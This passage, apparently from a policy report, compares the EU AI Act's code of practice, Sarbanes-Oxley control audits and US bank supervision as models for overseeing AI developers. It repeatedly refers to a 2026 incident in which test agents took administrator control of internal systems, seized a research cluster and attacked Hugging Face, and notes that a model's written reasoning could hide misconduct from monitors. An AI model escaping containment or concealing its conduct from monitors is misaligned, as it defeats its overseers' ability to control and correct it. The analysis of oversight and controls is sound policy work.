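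The code's Safety and Security chapter covers boards, risk officers and auditors, which Article 55 does not mention. Independent experts drafted the chapter over nine months at the Commission's request and completed it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Kodama and Chen list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the chapter's signatories, while Meta declined to sign.

Signing the code gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. A company that does not sign must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", for example by comparing its own measures with the code's. The Commission has warned that such a company may face more requests for information and for access to its models. Under the Act, the Commission must also consider a company's commitments under a code when it sets a fine.

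Signing the code does not give a company immunity. The code, reproduced in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), states that "adherence to the Code does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The Commission fines breaches of the Act, not of the code, so to penalise a broken promise it would have to show that it amounted to a failure under Article 55. The European standard is higher than SB 53's, but penalising a broken promise takes more steps.

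### Responsibility, resources and assurance

Signatories to the code commit to "defining clear responsibilities for managing the systemic risks stemming from their models" (Commitment 8). The European Commission's report *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, identifies four responsibilities that a company must assign: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.

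These closely follow the three lines model. A board committee can oversee the work. Executives who run research or products own the risks they create. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them, and under the code's preferred arrangement may not also run research or products. Assurance means checking whether the whole system is adequate and telling the board. A company must describe in its safety framework how it allocates these responsibilities, so an official can ask who held each one on a given day. For instance, an official could ask whether anyone at OpenAI who was independent of the research team had the job, on 27 June, of challenging the advice to let the test continue.

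Assurance is the weakest of the four. The code calls for internal assurance and, "as appropriate", external assurance, but it lists internal audit departments and outside auditors only as bodies a company may have. A signatory must normally let independent outsiders evaluate a new model, unless the model is about as safe as an earlier one, or safer. Those evaluators examine what the model can do, so they could test it thoroughly without learning that engineers had muted the alerts.

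The code also commits companies to "allocating appropriate resources" to the people responsible for risk. The Commission's report divides these resources into staff, money, information and computing power. Information and computing power are easy to overlook. A safety team without a computing budget could not run chain-of-thought monitoring. In July, OpenAI's leaders had the authority to act but lacked the information.

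### Risk culture and people who report problems

The third part of Commitment 8 is "promoting a healthy risk culture". The code gives some practical signs of this, including that staff can challenge decisions about risk, that their pay and independence encourage honest assessments, and that people use the internal reporting channels. Another is an anonymous survey showing that staff feel comfortable raising concerns. An assessor could compare the survey results for a research team and a safety team, or for the months before and after a rushed launch.

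Signatories must remind workers of their whistleblower policy every year. They also promise "not retaliating in any form" against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that they learned through work for the company and reasonably believe is true. This seems to include the freelancers whom SB 53 leaves out. However, an engineer in San Francisco probably could not enforce a promise made in a voluntary European code. Kodama and Chen explain that the EU's whistleblowing directive gives enforceable protection to employees whose contracts fall under EU law. Most of the staff who run these tests presumably work in the United States.

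The experts who led the drafting recognised this weakness and called for a dedicated channel for reports about AI, with the same rights that whistleblowers have under national systems. Their statement accompanies the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, has since opened a confidential reporting tool. Employees can use it to send a warning, but it gives them no legal remedy if their employer punishes them.

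### Reviews and incident reports

A signatory must review its safety framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework, or its own adherence to it, has been seriously undermined. The signatory conducts the review itself, assessing whether the measures are adequate (design effectiveness) and whether it followed them (operating effectiveness), including any lapses and the reasons for them. The AI Office receives the full framework, but the public may see only a summary.

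The deadlines for reporting serious incidents are mostly shorter than California's. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It must update an unresolved report at least every four weeks and send a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. The reports must include the chain of events and a root cause analysis.

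OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, so a five-day deadline would have expired on 25 July. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the attack under the AI Act. The attack did not meet any reporting threshold in California. Even the European rules would probably not have produced a warning in June, because an agent that breaks a network limit inside the company has not yet caused serious harm.

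The code does address how companies lose track of early signs. It says that information leading up to an incident is often "dispersed and may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of it, and that companies should already have a process for keeping such records. This is meant to prevent losses like the one in early July, when OpenAI's rebuild of the shared service wiped the message board.

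### The AI Office's powers

The mildest power that took effect on 2 August is a formal request for documents and information. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains that if a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for failing to respond. If the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if a systemic risk needs investigating, the AI Office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including the source code.

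If an evaluation gives serious grounds for concern, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk. It can also restrict a model's availability, or have it withdrawn or recalled from the EU market. The company may offer commitments before the Commission orders anything, and the Commission can make them binding. This would work much like a US consent order, and could turn OpenAI's voluntary rule on severe alerts into a legal obligation.

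The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher figure for any company with turnover above €500 million. For one with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be

0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million,

compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. The same maximum applies to a company that gives incomplete or misleading answers. This could matter more than the fine for the underlying failure, given California's complaint about OpenAI's answers to its subpoena.

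The AI Office's power to request information is probably more useful for examining internal controls than its power to evaluate models, because requests let it obtain logs, internal messages and incident records.

### The first requests and what followed

Accounts differ on when the Commission sent its first requests for information. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that it sent them to more than 30 companies on 1 September and that they covered safety, security and copyright. Mätzler, whose law firm represents companies that have to comply with the Act, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's interview with Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, supports the earlier date, since it was published on 26 August and described the requests as sent that week. *Bruselas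 manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that the Commission confirmed the requests at its midday briefing on 1 September, which probably explains the later date.

More than 30 companies received the questions about copyright. The safety questions went to some developers of the most advanced models, whom Virkkunen did not name. She told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how they prevented people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitored models after release. In October she added that the security questions covered whether models ran in environments they could not break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

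The Commission's tone sharpened in September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned recalling models as an option in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the summer's incidents. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report that Constantin cites.

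The Commission further asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions are sensible, but a company could answer the one about its practices by listing new policies without providing records of their use.

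Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). In early December, the Commission said it had only requested information and was still assessing the replies.

The AI Office may not have enough staff to examine them closely. Agence Europe reported before the powers took effect that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The safety chapter's drafters had recommended 100 for the safety unit alone, although they expected the strictest duties to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. Uuk also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups urge the EU to build the capacity to check what companies declare, for example about their computing use and test results.

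### Models kept for internal use

Virkkunen considers the existing rules adequate for agents that escape human control, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Lawyers cited by Constantin disagree, because the Act exempts research. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out those used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", and another provision excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market.

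Article 55 covers systemic risks that come from developing a model as well as from selling or using it. The code requires signatories to assess risks continuously over a model's whole life, including development before release, and their frameworks must take account of the "models they are developing, making available on the market, and/or using". The Act's introductory recitals exempt some models that a company uses purely internally, but not models with systemic risk, which should always be subject to the relevant duties. Courts can use a recital to interpret an article but not to override it.

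How strong these arguments are depends on what the company does with the model.

| Use of the model | Argument that the duties apply | Argument that they do not |
|---|---|---|
| On sale in the EU and also tested internally | The research exemption covers only the period before release | The company may have tested a different version from the one on sale |
| In development and intended for release | The Act covers risks from development, and the code covers the model's whole life | The exemption applies until release |
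| At work inside the company, for example writing code, but never sold | This is ordinary use rather than research, and the recitals favour covering models with systemic risk | The company has not placed the model on the EU market |
| A research prototype used only in tests | The company promised in the code to take account of models it is developing or using | The definition excludes such a model |

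OpenAI's prototype belongs in the last row, where the case for applying the Act is weakest. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That argument is plausible if the Commission relies on the code's broad wording, but the code cannot extend the Act to a model the Act does not cover.

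The Commission might do better to focus on GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model that played a smaller part in the attack. If OpenAI had already put it on the EU market by 11 July, the exemption for unreleased models would not apply. According to Cornelißen, the Commission has declined to say which versions are available in the EU.

The Commission could also investigate the controls that protect both released models and prototypes. On 19 July OpenAI's agents took full control of one of its research clusters. If that cluster held the weights of a model on sale in Europe, the Commission could ask whether OpenAI had met its duty to protect that model, even though the attack came from inside. OpenAI would then have to explain its network limits, alerts and incident response, and the Commission would not first have to prove that the Act covers the prototype. But this works only if a released model was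 also at risk, so the Commission might have no case against a developer that kept its prototypes on entirely separate machines.

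## Sarbanes-Oxley: executives certify controls and auditors test them

California and the European Union leave AI developers to judge most of their own controls. US securities law is stricter about accounting. It requires most large listed companies to have outside auditors test their financial controls every year and publish an opinion on whether the controls work. Congress created this requirement in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after two large accounting frauds.

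Enron, an energy company, had hidden debts in partnerships that its finance chief ran. WorldCom, a telephone company, had recorded billions of dollars of running costs as investments, which made losses look like profits. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had approved both companies' accounts, but WorldCom's internal auditors uncovered the false entries there. WorldCom filed for bankruptcy in July 2002, seven months after Enron, and Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act within days.

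### Who vouches for what

Under section 302 of the Act, a company's chief executive and finance chief sign every quarterly and annual report. They certify that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, that they are responsible for the company's controls, and that they have told the auditor and the board's audit committee about significant weaknesses. Section 906 adds criminal penalties. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report faces a fine of up to $5 million and 20 years in prison, according to *SOX Compliance Requirements for Public Companies*. Prosecutors still have to prove what the executive knew. (Britain's rules for banks go further and make named managers answer for particular areas.)

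Section 404(a) requires managers to assess each year whether the company's controls over financial reporting work. Section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to test those controls and give an opinion, which accountants call attestation. Companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares are exempt from attestation, and so are many with low revenue. "Emerging growth companies", which have annual revenue below $1.235 billion, are also exempt, but can keep that status for at most five years.

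A company chooses and pays its own auditor, so the Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee auditors. The PCAOB is a private nonprofit under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator. It registers accounting firms, writes their standards, inspects their work and can punish them (GAO, *Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, 2025).

### Testing one control

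Suppose a company pays 12,000 supplier invoices a year, worth $300 million. Before each payment, a manager outside the purchasing department must match the invoice to an order and a delivery record. This control is meant to stop the company from recording and paying for goods that never arrived.

Under PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard for these audits, the auditor starts from the financial statements, asks "what could go wrong?", and picks the controls that address the largest risks. The auditor then does a walkthrough, following one invoice from its arrival to the final accounts with the same documents and software that staff use, and asks staff at each important step what they think the rule requires. The walkthrough usually shows whether a control is well designed. A control that let the manager approve invoices for purchases he had ordered himself, for example, would fail at this stage.

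To test whether the control works in practice, the auditor draws a random sample from the full list of payments. The PCAOB ranks the types of evidence from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. Asking staff is never enough on its own. In this example, the auditor would look for the manager's approval on each sampled payment and then match the three documents again. If the auditor does this in September, they must also obtain some evidence covering the rest of the financial year.

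Auditors commonly test 25 to 60 instances of a control that runs many times a day. If staff skip the check on a share p of payments, the chance that n sampled payments are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The bound is about 11% for 25 tests without a failure and about 5% for 60. So even if all 25 tests pass, the auditor cannot rule out that staff skipped the check on more than 1,300 of the 12,000 payments. A single failure among the 25 raises the bound to about 18%. The auditor would need about 300 tests without a failure to lower it to 1%. Auditors accept the looser bounds partly because they also check the accounts directly, so they may still find errors that a faulty control missed.

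### From a deficiency to a material weakness

Suppose that four of the 25 payments lacked the check. The auditor has found a deficiency and must grade it by whether there is a "reasonable possibility" that the company's controls would miss an error, and how large that error could be. The lowest grade is a plain deficiency. A significant deficiency is serious enough to report to the audit committee. A material weakness leaves a reasonable possibility that the company will miss a material error, one large enough to matter to investors.

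If the threshold for this company is $10 million, false invoices would have to make up only about 3% of the $300 million that the faulty control covers to reach it. The company might reply that its finance director reviews every payment above $1 million, but that review would miss false invoices for $50,000 each, and 200 of them would reach the threshold. The auditor would probably call the faulty control a material weakness.

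If a company has even one material weakness, its managers cannot call its controls effective and its auditor has to give an adverse opinion. Several lesser deficiencies can add up to a material weakness if they affect the same account. Fraud by senior managers, however small the sum, is a sign of a material weakness.

Under the PCAOB's standard, the severity of a weakness in controls depends on what errors the controls could miss, whether or not one has happened. An auditor can therefore report a weakness without showing that a false invoice got through. For AI regulators, this is the most useful part of the Sarbanes-Oxley approach. By 5 July, OpenAI knew that agents in its tests had taken administrator control of an internal service. An assessor applying the same rule could have reported a material weakness that day, before the agents reached Hugging Face.

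### What attestation costs and what it buys

The costs fall most heavily on small companies. In the Act's early years, the smallest listed companies paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees per $100 of revenue, compared with 13 cents at companies worth over $1 billion, according to Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms*. GAO followed a small sample of companies from 2019 to 2023 and found that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year a company lost its exemption. Companies also have internal compliance costs, which averaged about $1.8 million among those with revenue above $10 billion in a 2023 survey by the consulting firm Protiviti.

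Some small companies seem to have stayed small to avoid the rule. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (2009) found that companies below the $75 million line invested less, paid out more cash to shareholders and announced more bad news than comparable companies. All of these would help keep down the value of their publicly held shares.

The benefits are harder to measure. One test is how often companies restate their accounts, which means correcting published figures. GAO reproduces an SEC analysis of material restatements between 2014 and 2016.

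| Type of company | Does an auditor attest? | Average share restating each year |
|---|---|---|
| Large ($700 million or more in publicly held shares) | Yes | 1.5% |
| Medium ($75 million to $700 million) | Yes | 2.7% |
| Small (under $75 million) | No | 2.5% |
| Emerging growth | No | 4.0% |

Small companies without attestation restated their accounts about as often as medium-sized ones with it. This suggests that attestation adds little, but the count includes only errors that somebody found, and an auditor who tests controls may find more. Emerging growth companies restated more often, but they are also younger, which could explain part of the gap.

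Attestation also often fails to give early warning. In a 2023 study that GAO reviewed, auditors had criticised the controls of only 34% of companies whose accounts later proved unreliable. The other 66% had received a favourable opinion, which the auditor revised after the problem became public. A 2017 study of 127 frauds found that auditors had reported material weaknesses beforehand in 36 (28%). Such reports did help predict whether a fraud would come to light within three years, but a clean opinion is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

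Investors may still value the auditor's attestation. If they trust a company's accounts less, they pay less for its shares, which raises its cost of capital. Researchers have looked for this effect among emerging growth companies, which a 2012 law exempted from attestation. One 2017 study found that these companies sold their shares at a larger discount when they went public than similar companies had before the law, and another found wider gaps between the prices at which traders would buy and sell. The law also relaxed disclosure rules, so neither result isolates the effect of attestation.

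Studies disagree on whether the benefits outweigh the costs. Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, used the $75 million line as a natural experiment and concluded that compliance made reported earnings more cautious but reduced the market value of small companies on net. But SEC staff, in a 2011 study of companies with $75 million to $250 million of publicly held shares, found no specific evidence that the savings from an exemption would justify the loss of investor protection, according to Claims Journal (2011).

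The leading AI developers can easily afford an audit of their safety controls, but it is unclear whether the audit would find anything. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026). Even if the audit cost fifty times Protiviti's figure for a large company, it would take about half a percent of that quarter's revenue.

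### What an AI developer could certify

No executive can honestly certify that a model is safe. An executive could certify that particular controls ran during the past quarter, for example:

- Before every hacking test, an automatic check confirmed that the test machine could reach only the addresses the plan allowed.
- Monitoring software covered every training run and evaluation on the company's list, and the list was complete.
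- After every severe alert, staff paused the run within 30 minutes or recorded proof that the alert was false.
- The executives told the board and the outside assessor about every serious weakness they knew of, including each case in which a model got past its limits.

The last statement might have done the most good at OpenAI, where news of the agents' message board did not reach the leaders who needed it. An executive who had to sign such a statement at the end of June would have had a personal reason to ask every team what it had seen. However, managers might learn to keep bad news from whoever signs, so the assessor would also have to test how warnings reach senior executives.

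Two of the audit rules would transfer almost unchanged. The first is that asking a company about its controls is not sufficient evidence. Because of a misunderstanding with its contractor, Anthropic believed that its test machines were offline. A financial auditor could not have relied on what either company said, and would have inspected the machines or repeated the connection test. The second rule is that an auditor must withdraw or decline to give an opinion if the company restricts the scope of the work. METR's investigators accepted OpenAI's limits on their work, so under this rule they could not have given an opinion on the company's controls.

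### Where the comparison with accounting breaks down

Accountants have settled rules on how to record a sale or a debt, so an auditor can often recalculate a figure and show that it is wrong. There are no comparable rules for containing an AI model. The PCAOB tells auditors to judge controls against a "suitable, recognized" framework, usually COSO's, but an assessor of AI controls might have only the developer's own safety framework, which can be vague. Certification therefore requires someone to write more precise standards first, at least for basic controls such as network isolation.

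The sampling arithmetic also works against rare events. A developer that had six severe alerts in a year, and handled all six correctly, could still have a failure rate as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/6) = 39%.

The formula is almost useless for catastrophes. Five years without one would show only that the yearly chance was below about 45%, assuming the risk stayed the same, which it would not. An auditor can test whether staff carried out a control but cannot tell from such a short record how often catastrophes will happen.

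Developers can partly solve this by creating more events to test. An assessor could stage 60 false emergencies over a year, without warning the staff on duty, and check whether they paused the run each time. Sixty successes would bring the bound down to 5%. However, staff might recognise the drills, and drills don't test whether the monitor would notice a kind of misbehaviour that nobody thought to stage. Failures also tend to cluster, as when an engineer mutes the alerts for a week, but the formula assumes they are independent.

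Automatic controls are easier to check. If test machines recorded a connection test before every run, software could check all the records, so the assessor would not need to take a sample. The assessor would only need to be confident that the list of runs was complete and that nobody had altered the records.

Financial auditors can also set an upper limit on the size of most mistakes, because a company can generally overstate an account by no more than the amount it has recorded, but the damage from an escaped model has no such limit. If assessors treated every flaw that could conceivably contribute to a disaster as a material weakness, every developer would have dozens, and the label would no longer distinguish serious flaws from minor ones. It would be more practical to define the threshold by the type of event, such as a reasonable possibility that a model reaches an outside organisation's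 systems without anyone noticing within an hour.

An auditor gives an opinion on controls as of one date, the end of the financial year. A company that repairs a weakness early enough for the auditor to test the repair can therefore still receive a clean opinion. This is tolerable for annual accounts, because the company prepares them after that date. But an AI developer's controls could fail badly in July, be fixed by September and pass in December, so an opinion on them would have to cover the whole year.

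Finally, models can behave more like dishonest employees than faulty machines. The PCAOB warns that controls are usually more likely to miss fraud than honest error, because people who commit fraud try to hide it. A model's written reasoning could likewise conceal misconduct, so an assessor who relied on that reasoning, as Anthropic's after-the-fact monitors did, could miss it.

### What a stock-market listing changes

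Anthropic is now subject to the Act. It filed to go public on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November. Anthropic (2026) announced the next day that it had closed the offering, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each for about $93.5 billion. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that this was the largest initial public offering ever, ahead of that of SpaceX, which owns xAI.

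Anthropic's executives must now certify its financial reports, but the audit of its controls comes later. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) identifies the company as a "non-accelerated filer", a category that is exempt from auditor attestation and includes newly listed companies. SEC rules normally give a newly listed company until its second annual report to include both the managers' assessment of its controls and the auditor's opinion, which for Anthropic should mean early 2028.

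In May 2026 the SEC proposed to lengthen the exemption from auditor attestation to cover every company's first five years on the market. After that, a company would need attestation only if its publicly held shares had been worth at least $2 billion for two years running. BDO's *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status and Extend Disclosure and Reporting Accommodations* notes that managers would still have to report on their own controls. If the SEC adopts the rule as proposed, no auditor would have to attest to Anthropic's controls until about 2032.

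Georgiev (2026), a law professor, told the SEC that about 1,600 companies, 58% of those that now need attestation, would no longer need it. Among them is GE Vernova, an energy equipment maker with $144 billion of publicly held shares. He considers the evidence that lower compliance costs lead more companies to go public "mixed at best". An exemption meant to spare small companies a disproportionate expense makes little sense for a company that has just raised tens of billions of dollars.

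Even a full audit would cover only Anthropic's accounts. An auditor would test who can approve a payment or record a sale, and would have no reason to ask whether a test machine was online. The SEC has tried to apply the law more broadly. After Russian hackers used software from SolarWinds to get into US government networks, the SEC argued that the company's poor cybersecurity was a failure of internal accounting controls. A federal judge rejected that argument in 2024, holding that the law concerned financial accounting, and the SEC dropped the rest of the case in 2025.

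A listed company must also tell investors about serious risks to its business. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warns in its filing of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to people other than investors. The larger problem for judging controls is that such warnings are general. SpaceX cautions in its *S-1/A* that it "may not be able to identify or resolve all AI-related issues" before they arise, which would be true whatever the quality of its controls.

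The duty in the Act most relevant to AI safety is probably section 302's requirement that executives maintain "disclosure controls", the procedures that bring important information to the people who decide what to tell investors. In 2023 the video game company Activision Blizzard paid $35 million to settle SEC charges, including one that it had no proper procedure for passing employees' complaints of workplace misconduct to those people. By the same reasoning, the SEC could ask a listed AI developer how its executives would learn that a model had escaped. The settlement doesn't bind courts, though, and the duty covers only information that matters to investors. It might require a company to report an escape internally, but it wouldn't require the company to stop the test.

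## Wells Fargo, TD Bank and Silicon Valley Bank: examiners, orders and growth caps

US bank regulators can restrict a bank's growth until it repairs its controls. US securities law requires executives and auditors to report on a company's financial controls, but it gives officials no such power. In 2018 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, ordered Wells Fargo to stop growing until its controls improved, and the restriction lasted more than seven years. Another regulator imposed a similar cap on TD Bank in 2024. Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in 2023, never faced a growth cap, although its examiners had found many of the weaknesses that brought it down.

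### From an examination to an order

Three federal agencies examine US banks: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. Examiners typically visit a small bank every 12 to 18 months. A large bank has a dedicated team of examiners, who meet its managers and read its internal reports throughout the year. They also conduct several examinations a year on specific subjects, such as how quickly the bank could raise cash.

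If examiners find a weakness that the bank has to fix, they send its managers and directors a "matter requiring attention", or a "matter requiring immediate attention" if the problem is urgent. The bank must fix the weakness by a deadline. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments*, examiners have to describe in each finding both the deficiency and what a sound state would be. At the end of 2025, the 41 largest institutions the Federal Reserve supervises had 457 open findings, an average of 11 each.

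These findings are confidential. *Testimony of Jeremy R. Newell* (2023) told Congress that the agencies treat unauthorised disclosure as a crime. Newell, who once worked at the Federal Reserve, is a fellow of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, but he was speaking for himself. Secrecy protects the sensitive information that banks hand over, but it prevents outsiders from judging whether the examiners are doing their job. An AI regulator would face the same choice. Publishing a finding that a developer's test machines could reach the internet would show attackers where to look, but keeping it secret would prevent outsiders from knowing if the developer had ignored it.

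Examiners also rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, asset quality, management, earnings, access to cash and exposure to market movements. Even without a formal order, a poor rating can prevent a bank from opening branches, starting new activities or buying a competitor.

The agencies can take enforcement action over serious problems. The mildest step is a memorandum of understanding, a private agreement in which the bank promises to fix specific problems. Stronger steps are fines and public cease-and-desist orders, which can limit the bank's growth. Examiners mostly decide for themselves when to take the next step. One exception is that a bank whose capital falls below legal minimums faces restrictions that tighten as its capital declines.

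### Wells Fargo: seven years under a cap

Wells Fargo gave its branch staff demanding targets for selling accounts and cards. Many employees met them by opening accounts that customers had not asked for, roughly 1.5 million between 2011 and 2015, according to The WBK Firm's *The Federal Reserve Imposes Limits on a National Bank’s Growth*.

The bank had rules against this and dismissed about 5,300 employees for breaking them, but kept the targets until the scandal became public in 2016. An inquiry by its independent directors later found that the retail division's risk staff reported to the head of that division, so the second line in the three lines model worked for the first. The equivalent at an AI developer would be a safety reviewer whose manager is judged on how many training runs the team finishes.

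In 2016 two federal agencies and the Los Angeles City Attorney fined Wells Fargo $185 million, less than 1% of a year's profit. On 2 February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets. The Fed said in *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018) that the bank had pursued growth without managing all its main risks, and that as a result serious compliance failures had not been properly reported to the board.

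The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist* (2018) capped Wells Fargo's assets at their total on 31 December 2017. Each quarter, the bank compared that total with its average assets for that quarter and the previous one, taken from a form it already had to file. Because the cap applied to an average, the bank could absorb a brief inflow of deposits without breaking the order.

Wells Fargo estimated that the cap would reduce its 2018 profit by $300 million to $400 million, according to Zee Business' *Fed orders Wells Fargo to halt growth over compliance issues*. That was about twice the 2016 fines. The bank planned to cut corporate deposits and trading assets so that its core businesses could keep growing.

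To have the cap removed, the bank first had to submit two plans within 60 days, one for better oversight by the board and one for managing compliance and operational risks. The plans had to include:

- a risk department independent of the business, with its own route to the board
- a procedure for identifying serious problems and reporting them upwards
- pay rules with consequences for breaking the bank's policies
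- tests of both the design and the execution of controls.

After the Federal Reserve accepted the plans, the bank had to carry them out and hire an outside expert acceptable to the Federal Reserve to review the results. The cap would end only when the Federal Reserve was satisfied with all of this. The order also required a second outside review after the changes had become routine, to check that they worked and would last.

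The order gave the bank until 30 September 2018 to complete the first review. But the Federal Reserve did not remove the cap until June 2025, when it confirmed that the bank had met all the conditions for removal. It ended the rest of the order in March 2026, after the second review.

Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, credited Wells Fargo's repair of its controls to "focused management leadership, strong board oversight, and strict supervision", as quoted in Reg Report's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025). The case is good evidence that a cap can keep a company working on its controls for much longer than a fine would. It is weaker evidence that a cap protects anyone in the meantime, because the bank could continue all its existing business. In December 2022, nearly five years after the cap began, the federal consumer-finance regulator ordered Wells Fargo to pay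 $3.7 billion over its handling of car loans, mortgages and deposit accounts.

### TD Bank: an inadequate programme as an offence

Fake accounts are illegal whatever controls a bank has. US law on money laundering goes further and makes the compliance programme itself a duty. Under the Bank Secrecy Act and its regulations, a bank's programme must have five parts:

- written policies, procedures and internal controls
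- a named person in charge of compliance
- continuing training for staff
- independent testing of the programme
- checks on who its customers are and what they use their accounts for.

According to the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.*, the tenth-largest bank in the United States failed to update its anti-money-laundering programme for known risks between January 2014 and October 2023 because senior executives put a "flat cost paradigm" first. Prosecutors also found that from 2018 to April 2024 the bank's automated monitoring left out 92% of its transactions by volume, worth about $18.3 trillion.

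This was a failure of design, since software cannot flag payments it never receives. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors had a similar gap in July 2026.

One drug-trafficking group exploited TD's weaknesses by bribing employees, and laundered more than $470 million, according to ICIJ's *TD Bank hit with $3B penalty in U.S. money laundering settlement*. In October 2024 the bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money, to fail to file accurate reports of large cash transactions, and to fail to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme. The IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024) puts the Justice Department's share of the penalties at more than $1.8 billion. With civil penalties, the total was just over $3.1 billion, according to Money Laundering Bulletin's *TD Bank fined US$3bn for BSA failings*.

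The OCC also barred TD's two US banks from growing beyond their combined assets as of September 2024, about $434 billion. It can order them to shrink by up to 7% for each year they fail to make the changes it required. TD also had to accept independent monitors, for three years under its plea agreement and four under its settlement with the Treasury's anti-money-laundering unit.

For AI regulators, the charge over TD's compliance programme matters more than the size of the penalties, because prosecutors did not have to show that TD had lied to customers about its controls or that a particular gap had led to a particular crime. California has no comparable charge to rely on in its suit against OpenAI.

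A legislature could similarly require AI developers to have written containment procedures, a named person in charge, trained staff, independent testing, and an up-to-date list of which models are running and what they can access. OpenAI seems to have lacked such a list in July.

Still, TD was under federal supervision throughout the years its programme was inadequate. The legal duty made the failure easier to punish, but somebody had to notice the problem and make the bank fix it.

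### Silicon Valley Bank: 31 findings and no order

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies and their investors, grew from $71 billion to more than $211 billion in assets between 2019 and 2021. It put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew more than $40 billion, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. California's banking regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

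The Federal Reserve's review, completed seven weeks later, lists 31 findings that were still open when the bank closed, 12 of them marked for immediate attention. The oldest dated from June 2019. Examiners had criticised the bank's planning for a sudden loss of deposits in November 2021, and its board, risk management and internal audit in May 2022.

Examiners were slow to reflect these criticisms in the bank's ratings. They rated its access to cash "strong" every year from 2017 to 2021. A new team took over when the bank passed $100 billion in assets. In autumn 2021 the team considered rating the bank's governance deficient, but decided it lacked enough evidence to overturn a satisfactory rating that the previous team had given only months earlier, so it carried out another examination first. The team lowered the rating in August 2022. Under the Federal Reserve's rules, the lower rating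 should normally have led to a memorandum of understanding, but officials were still drafting the memorandum when the bank failed almost seven months later.

The review gives several reasons for the delay. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticising them. In 2021 they told the bank to expect a memorandum about its computer systems, then dropped it because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. There were also too few examiners, and the hours they spent on the bank fell between 2017 and 2019 while it was growing fast. In December 2022 the new team had 15 full-time staff, although the Federal Reserve had approved 20 posts.

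The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* mainly blames Silicon Valley Bank's directors and managers, who changed their assumptions to make risks look smaller instead of reducing them. But it also concludes that supervisors deliberated too much and kept gathering evidence when they should have acted. As at OpenAI on 27 June, the people watching had seen the problem but did not force anyone to stop.

### The argument over process

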